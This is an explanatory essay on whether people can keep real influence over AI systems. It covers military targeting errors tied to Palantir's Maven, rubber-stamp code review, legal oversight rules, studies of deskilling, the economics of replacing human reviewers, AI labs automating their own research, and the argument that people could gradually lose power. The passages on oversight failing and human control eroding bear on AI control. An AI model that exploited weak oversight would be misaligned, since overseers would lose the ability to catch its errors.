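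Several points are in dispute:

- Some staff relied too heavily on Maven, the officials say, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people maintained the stale records. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports this, along with a question from more than 120 members of Congress about whether anyone had verified the target.
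- Experts quoted in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* think human oversight of such strikes is becoming a rubber stamp. One case can't establish that for the other thousand targets.

The stale record was a human mistake, and speed made it less likely that anybody would catch it. A slower process might also have missed it, because the reviewers and the software relied on the same wrong entry. Extra reviewers working from that entry would have added little. To catch the mistake, somebody had to check a fresh source, such as a recent image. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some.

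Some people clearly did have influence. The administration demanded an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's leaders cut the civilian-harm teams. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the targeting systems serve to produce as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. People still had to judge that, and in his view leaders got it wrong.

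### Code review at twice the volume

Software reviewers have faced the same pressure without any visible disaster. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the product. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

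The total volume more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of code changes | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of the changes without comment, both before and after. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that each person could give careful attention to only a fairly fixed number of changes, and that nearly all the extra ones were approved with little scrutiny.

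Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Another is that people had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The harm could also be slow to appear, because reverts miss subtle defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out these harms, and they studied only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

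Silent approval can still be a decision. A reviewer who reads a sound change and clicks "approve" is like the expert with nothing to correct. But for the 32% of changes that no person reviewed, only the author could have influenced the code before it went in.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish open-source AI code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with traces of AI was typically eight points lower. That gap vanishes after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who direct many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that a person made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review, and contributors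 with little ownership of the code got quicker approval than core members.

The company could accept losing some review because somebody can undo a bad change the next day, so people keep some influence after the event. That reason doesn't apply in war, and nobody could undo the strike on Minab. The case for slowing down to let a person judge is therefore much stronger when a mistake is permanent, even if the person would rarely find one.

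### Requiring a human by law

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper and argued that they fail. His main reason is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably notice the machine's errors. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and shifts the blame for their errors from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

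The evidence on human performance is more mixed than Green's argument may suggest. The clinicians in the spinal X-ray study were usually right when they held firm against the AI, and Shaw and Nave found that small payments and feedback doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. But Green's proposal allows for such cases, because an agency could cite them as its evidence. A more practical worry is that a small town council may have neither the money to test its overseers nor the expertise to judge a test. Its members might then approve whatever the supplier submits, so the rubber-stamping would move from the overseers to the council.

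The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in 2019 that when a complex automated system fails, the human in it may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities". She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Defenders of human sign-off can argue that people look harder when they will have to answer for the result. This is plausible for the bored clerk, who has the file and the time, but accountability does little for a reviewer whose records all contain the same false information. Whoever should be held responsible, blaming a person with no real influence won't prevent the next error.

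The writer Cory Doctorow worries about people becoming "reverse centaurs", his term for people who serve as a machine's assistants and have to keep up with its pace. One of his examples is a hospital that fires most of its radiologists and leaves the rest to check the AI's diagnoses at high speed, mainly so that there is somebody to blame. Licklider made a similar complaint about systems in which people are there to help the machine.

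Doctorow's hospital is imagined, and real programmes show that a machine can direct people without rushing them. In the Swedish mammography trial, software decided how many radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists had less to read and still judged every scan. The reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied look more like reverse centaurs, because their colleagues' AI tools filled their queue. The two cases differ in whether managers used the time that AI saved to give each judgement more attention or to push more work through.

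The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

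This comes close to the test of real influence, but the articles on oversight don't mention time, unless "support" includes it. They also don't require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors, which is the evidence Green wants.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

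EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An office that employs a clerk just to approve every automated decision may therefore be breaking the law.

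The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight duties won't apply to the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025.

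## Whether people keep the skill that partnership needs

European law requires competent overseers, but people may lose their competence, or never acquire it, when a machine does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

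### The operator who has to take over

An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who has only watched an automated plant for a long time may have become a beginner again. Yet they take over only when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults can also fade, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone doesn't supply it. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

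Nobody can watch for a rare fault for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The hardest case, for Bainbridge, is a computer that makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough. She calls checking those decisions "an impossible task" for the operator.

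Deskilling can mean losing an ability or never forming it, and researchers need different evidence for each. To show loss, they have to find that experts do worse without AI than they did before they started using it. To show that an ability never formed, they can compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, testing both groups without AI.

### Loss among experienced doctors

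In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that sometimes become cancer. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that matters most for cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

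That is a large drop in three months, but the two periods may have differed in season or patient mix, and the study had no comparison group without the software. Each doctor averaged only about 42 unaided procedures before and 34 after, which is too few to say much about individual doctors.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

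| Endoscopists | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors had returned to their starting level. The software helped them while it was on, but they apparently learned little from it, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. Three of these doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect. Of all 13 doctors, six found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five more often, and two about as often.

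In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they had used the software than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, so the Norwegian result probably rules out a lasting loss of that size but not a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures, while the Norwegians had given it up. Another study found that endoscopists move their eyes less across the screen when software marks polyps, and that habit might carry over into unaided work and then fade. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software enough to lose skill. It didn't improve their detection, and some of them disliked its sound signal. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study followed anyone through years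 of daily use, the situation Bainbridge had in mind.

### Skills that never form

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers have randomised who gets the AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had a chatbot that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

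The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find a fault in code and explain it. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people need practice to keep a skill, though the tasks took only about half an hour.

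They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
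| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks. Someone who scored 39% might learn Trio well the following week, and nobody in the study needed the library for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from AI agents, which leave the person even less to do. That seems likely, but they tested only a chatbot.

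*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a school experiment that also varied the kind of help. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, this group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and most of the later harm disappeared.

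The researchers assigned the versions, so the difference can't be due to keener students picking the better one. This makes the experiment the strongest evidence that learning depends on how the AI helps. It lasted only part of a school year, though, and doesn't show that anybody lost mathematics they already knew. More worryingly, Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, and people who don't notice a gap in their knowledge have no reason to practise.

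*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together newer studies, which don't all agree. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that those who had used AI did worse afterwards without it, by about 0.4 standard deviations, with the harm concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven points lower than the others. But when Contractor and Reyes studied 211 people under supervision, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among those who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while the AI only assessed and guided them, and they improved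 by almost one standard deviation.

Fan thinks results depend on who does the thinking, though no trial has randomised that directly. Researchers can assign a chatbot that gives hints, but a student can still use it lazily. Fan also points out that trials test unaided ability in at most about a thousand people, while AI companies see millions of conversations but never learn what the users can do alone. One exception is a learning platform with its own tests. After ChatGPT's release, the platform's users spent less time on problems AI could solve, did worse on supervised tests and did better on unsupervised ones. Other things changed in those years, but that combination is hard to explain without AI. Nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skill across a whole population.

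### Learning from a stronger machine

Unlike the students with the ordinary chatbot, Go players study with AI and then play alone, and they learn from the result how they did. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the strong Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning and compared it with the chance after the program's own best move. A smaller difference meant a better move.

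By this measure, professional play barely improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and other strong programs soon followed. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that nobody had tried in the same sequence lowered a player's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points more than a familiar move did. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

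Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why players improved. Shin and colleagues found that human moves still improved when they left out the roughly 40% that matched the program's choice. Moves also improved from the 21st onwards, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, and so did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's line. The study has no comparison group, and its measure counts a good move as bad if KataGo misjudges it, but it's hard to name a cause other than the programs that would arrive so suddenly.

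Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that as professional players learned from AI, their knowledge advanced but diversity fell. This can be consistent with the rise in novelty, since players may all be abandoning old moves for the same new ones. They also may not understand what they have learned. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Kim, 2026), one leading player describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" rather than reasoning through each move.

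Researchers have also tried to teach players ideas from a chess program. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines of play that AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, chose and rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network that separated the two. They kept only patterns that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which ruled out more than 97%. They also discarded patterns that human games already explained well.

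Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

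Together, the four players went from about 13 right answers out of 52 to about 24. All four improved, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group that took both sets without the lesson. One player found AlphaZero's move for one idea before the lesson, then missed its move on a new puzzle about the same idea. Others mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a more familiar one. Schut and colleagues rightly call the study preliminary, but it still shows that top experts can probably learn from a program without anyone putting its ideas into words.

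This is good news for human competence, but less so for people's ability to correct machines. In both games, "better" means closer to what a stronger program would play. A player who learns only from the program may come to share its blind spots, much as the raters Gemini helped became more accurate overall but less useful as a check on it. People who correct a machine also need to learn from another source, such as real outcomes.

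### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Study and performance are seldom as separate at work as they are in Go, so what people learn depends on how they use AI on the job. Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz, Katherine Kellogg and François Candelon observed this in 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands to back. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) groups the consultants by working style.

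| Style | Share | How they worked | Result | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Went back and forth with the AI throughout | Among the most persuasive | How to use AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Gave the AI limited jobs and steered by their own expertise | Most accurate, among the most persuasive | More about their own field |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed most of the task over | Fastest | Neither |

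"Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than in chess, where it covers any team with a person in charge. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that it's no longer enough to ask whether people use AI, because the way they use it has "profound implications" for their skills. This pattern matches the programming study, in which people who had the AI write all the code were also the fastest and learned little.

The consultants picked their own style, so the study can't show that working as a centaur made anyone more accurate. Consultants who knew the subject well may have felt able to keep control, while those who knew less may have handed the task over. If so, telling self-automators to behave like centaurs won't achieve much until they know the subject better. Cyborgs were involved at every step and gained skill with the tool, but that skill doesn't by itself help anyone notice that a recommendation is wrong.

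### What to practise without the machine

For human correction to remain possible, people have to be right in most of the disagreements where they overrule the AI. They therefore need to keep the abilities they would use in those disagreements, which may be a small part of the original job. An organisation can find them in four steps:

1. List the machine's known or likely errors that a person could catch, and the situations in which people would have to do the whole job.
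2. Work out what a person must know or be able to do in each.
3. Check whether people still use that ability when they work with the AI.
4. Where they don't, test them without the AI on cases whose answers are known, and schedule practice if their scores are falling.

Shen and Tamkin argue that, for programmers, finding faults, reading code and understanding a library's basic ideas matter for oversight, while remembering exact syntax matters less and less. Radiologists at a site that uses autonomous triage need some practice on normal scans, in case the site has to suspend the triage. Practising only on suspicious scans would leave them slow, and perhaps too ready to recall healthy women.

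However, people may learn to check work by doing it. The programmers without AI got their debugging practice by writing code and having to find out why it broke. A trainee may therefore need to do a good deal of work that AI could do better, while an expert may need only refresher practice. Nobody knows how much is enough in either case. The Norwegian trial is slight evidence that experts may need little, but its doctors may not have depended on their software.

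Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that seemed laughable. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought engineers should rely on an automatic response for faults that leave only seconds to react. If they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

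Telling people to work unaided may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions on the same recruitment platform lowered this only to about 25%.

Ordinary records are a poor way to test whether somebody's skill is slipping. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided procedures before and 800 after to detect a fall from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's results. Testing people on recorded cases with known answers gives a result much sooner, particularly if the cases include some the AI got wrong. Planting errors in live work is also quicker, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if somebody artificially raises its failure rate, so staff should learn afterwards which errors were planted.

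If the test shows that people who are fully in practice still do no better than chance at spotting the cases the AI gets wrong, more unaided work won't enable them to correct it, and the organisation needs some other check.

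## Cost, speed and competition

A person who has kept their skill and catches the AI's errors still costs money and takes time. A company may therefore reasonably choose to run its AI alone, even when people working with the AI would get better results. This means workers can lose their place while they are still improving the results, unlike chess players, who lost their place beside the engine when they stopped doing so.

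### What comparative advantage promises

When people worry that machines will take all the work, economists often point to comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain by dividing work according to what each gives up to do it, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can write 20 analyses or 40 routine letters in an hour, and a person can write one analysis or ten letters. In the time each takes to write a letter, the AI could write half an analysis but the person only a tenth of one, so the person should write the letters. If a firm has eight hours of machine time and needs 40 letters, the AI working alone spends an hour on letters and finishes 140 analyses. If the person spends four hours writing the letters, the AI finishes 160.

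As long as machine time is scarce, the person still has useful work to do, but their pay can fall a long way. If an analysis sells for $10, an hour of machine time earns $200. An hour of the person's letter-writing frees 15 minutes of machine time, so nobody will pay them more than $50 for it. If the firm can rent more machine time at $8 an hour, the most anyone will pay drops to $2, even though the person writes letters as well as ever. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which were replaced by tractors. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work was worth less than their feed.

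The remaining work need not involve judgement either. In this example the analyses require judgement, and the AI writes all of them.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe an extreme version of the argument, in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Some hold that the AI would still gain from trading with people, because it would always have something better to do with its time. But people don't hire ants, partly because nobody can explain a job to an ant. The AI in the example needs 90 seconds to write a letter, so giving the job to a person saves it no time if briefing them and checking the result also takes 90 seconds.

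AI agents are still expensive in some workplaces. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October 2026, which over a working year would equal a salary of about $600,000. These figures are based on list prices, and the company's own costs are presumably lower.

### When a person is worth the wait

An organisation that cares only about its own returns should keep a person in a task if

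value of the added quality > wages + cost of delay

In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2025) imagines an AI that is instantly 95% accurate and a team that reaches 96% after 30 minutes of expensive human labour. He says an organisation would rightly choose the AI, but whether that is right depends on the cost of an error. At $60 an hour, the labour costs $30 per case and prevents one error per 100 cases, so each prevented error costs $3,000 plus the delay. That is far too much to prevent a mistake in a product description, but probably worth paying to prevent a missed cancer.

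The cost of delay depends on how fast the AI system works. Suppose a system produces engineering designs worth $4,000 each and waits while an engineer reviews each one. The review takes an hour, costs $100 in wages and raises the design's value by 10%.

| | Slow system | Fast system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce a design | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Value the review adds | $400 | $400 |
| Engineer's wage | $100 | $100 |
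| Output lost during the wait | $200 | $4,000 |
| Net result of the review | +$100 | −$3,700 |

The engineer is equally good in both columns, and in both the team produces better designs than the AI alone. To find where the answer changes, let V be the value of a design, g the fraction that the review adds, w the hourly wage, t the hours of review and T the hours the system needs for a design. The engineer is worth keeping if

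gV > wt + (V/T)t

With these numbers, T has to be more than 13 hours and 20 minutes. Someone who has a job because they add 10% could therefore lose it to a faster machine as well as to a more accurate one.

The example overstates the cost of waiting because it assumes that the system stands idle during the review. If the firm let it start the next design in the meantime, the main cost of delay would be redoing work when the engineer objects. But an engineer who takes an hour to review each design can only just keep up with a system that produces one an hour. If the system takes six minutes per design, the engineer can review only one in ten. The example also assumes that every design still sells for $4,000 when the firm makes 20 times as many. If the price falls, so does the cost of waiting, and quality may begin to distinguish one firm from another.

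Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep the engineer for reasons of caution or kindness. With the fast system, a firm that reviews every design earns $2,150 an hour after paying the engineer, while a rival that reviews none earns $4,000. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the firm. If the firm doesn't have to pay when a faulty design injures somebody, it will drop the engineer sooner than it should.

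### The slowest step

When a firm can't automate every step, the remaining human steps may become more valuable. If machines write code ten times faster but people still have to review and release it, the speed of review and release limits output. Economists call this the bottleneck or weak-link argument.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested it on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended.

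| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. The AI tools were not randomly assigned, and people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers matched developers on their earlier activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check, which reduces this concern. Counting releases may be a bigger problem, because one release can contain two new features or twenty.

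They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. At 0.25, and supposing for simplicity that the two inputs have equal weight, the standard formula becomes

output = (½m⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

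where m is the work arriving from the machine and h is the human effort.

| Machine work, m | Human effort, h | Output | Value of extra human effort, per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Even unlimited machine work raises output by only 26%, but it makes human effort about two and a half times as valuable. This is encouraging for people who work with AI, though the premium may not last even while their part of the work stays human. Programmers who no longer write code, for example, can move into reviewing, and the premium shrinks as more of them do.

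The bottleneck may also have little to do with judgement. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any marketplace. Perhaps the extra apps are poor, or perhaps people only want so many. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory. Some of the waiting there is presumably for physical processes.

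One AI company has seen a similar gap in its own work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while staff estimated in an internal survey that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks these figures probably overstate the real gain.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was writing more than 75% of its production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the findings. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the code changes, and they remained central to choosing directions, planning experiments and working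 out why a training run had gone wrong. The company's index of model capability was rising slightly faster than before April, by 0.118 points a month instead of 0.091, but the difference could be due to chance.

The 88% figure covers human work ranging from a one-line instruction to a full rewrite, so it doesn't measure how much judgement people exercised. The share of changes that agents handled alone grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but two measurements aren't enough to establish the trend. Agents would handle every change alone in about eight years if their share kept gaining the same number of points each month, or in about two years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

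Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports an interview in which Kavukcuoglu said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models. He may be right about models newer than the one in the report, but he gave the newspaper only a general impression, which is weaker evidence than the report's measurements.

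### When machines take the slow steps too

The bottleneck argument supports a premium on human effort only at the steps that machines can't do. In the formula, human effort is scarce because nothing else can supply h. If machines can supply it too, h grows along with m, output has no upper limit, and the premium disappears.

This has started to happen, but unevenly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve the models to users. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical,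 but if people were the bottleneck, researchers would probably be less willing to give up so many colleagues.

AI may be taking over some of the work of coming up with ideas too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the OpenAI researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. OpenAI says that, for now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or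 deploy a system. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled what happens if the process runs to its end. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, or "compute". For each kind of work,

work done = hours by people + compute used ÷ compute needed to match one hour

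He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, and growth comes from adding more compute. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because compute is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" because future growth doesn't need it.

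Comparative advantage also sets pay, and wages settle at the value of the compute that would reproduce the person's work. If the compute needed for an hour of a lawyer's work could earn $6 elsewhere, the lawyer earns about $6 an hour. So in the long run a job pays well when it is expensive for a machine to copy, however useful or skilled it is. The share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Workers aren't necessarily poor as a result, since a tiny share of an enormous economy can be a decent income, but they have little bargaining power.

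People would keep working in Restrepo's model, but mostly on things that growth doesn't depend on. The model also takes as given what counts as valuable, which depends on somebody's preferences. People without important jobs could still have a say as consumers, owners or voters, but whether they would have one is a political question outside the model.

### Assisting people or replacing them

Nothing described so far requires companies to build AI that replaces people, but the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, that too many of them try to. Alan Turing's test is whether a machine can pass for a human, and Brynjolfsson thinks this became the wrong goal. A machine that imitates people substitutes for them and lowers their bargaining power, while one that lets them do new things keeps them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what it earns. He argues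 that technologists, managers and policymakers have too much incentive to choose machines that imitate people, partly because American law taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. He calls this a trap because workers who lose economic power also lose the political power they would need to change course.

A tool that assists workers can also replace some of them. If it makes each programmer three times as productive, a firm with a fixed amount of work may lay off two thirds of them. Whether assistance protects jobs depends on how much more of the product people want, and the apps that already go unused suggest that demand for more software may be limited.

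Usage data give only a rough picture of how people work with AI. Anthropic sorts uses of its Claude models into automation, where the user hands the task over, and collaboration, which it calls augmentation whether or not it improves the result. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automation, compared with about 50% in its chat app. Much of that gap is expected, because companies that connect Claude directly to their software usually want it to run without anyone typing. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of collaboration had risen slightly in both by February. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that in Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, published in June, roughly half said AI could already do at least half of their work tasks.

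The figures cover users of one company's product and count every use equally, whatever its importance. They show no rush towards full automation in early 2026. Brynjolfsson's argument depends on businesses automating tasks that a person and an AI would do better together, and the figures can't show whether that is happening.

### Losing influence without deciding to

Many sensible choices of this kind could add up to a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power or any single transformative advance.

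They argue that these systems serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to make it and pass it on. Because people can strike, emigrate, stop paying or stop listening, the powerful have to take some account of them.

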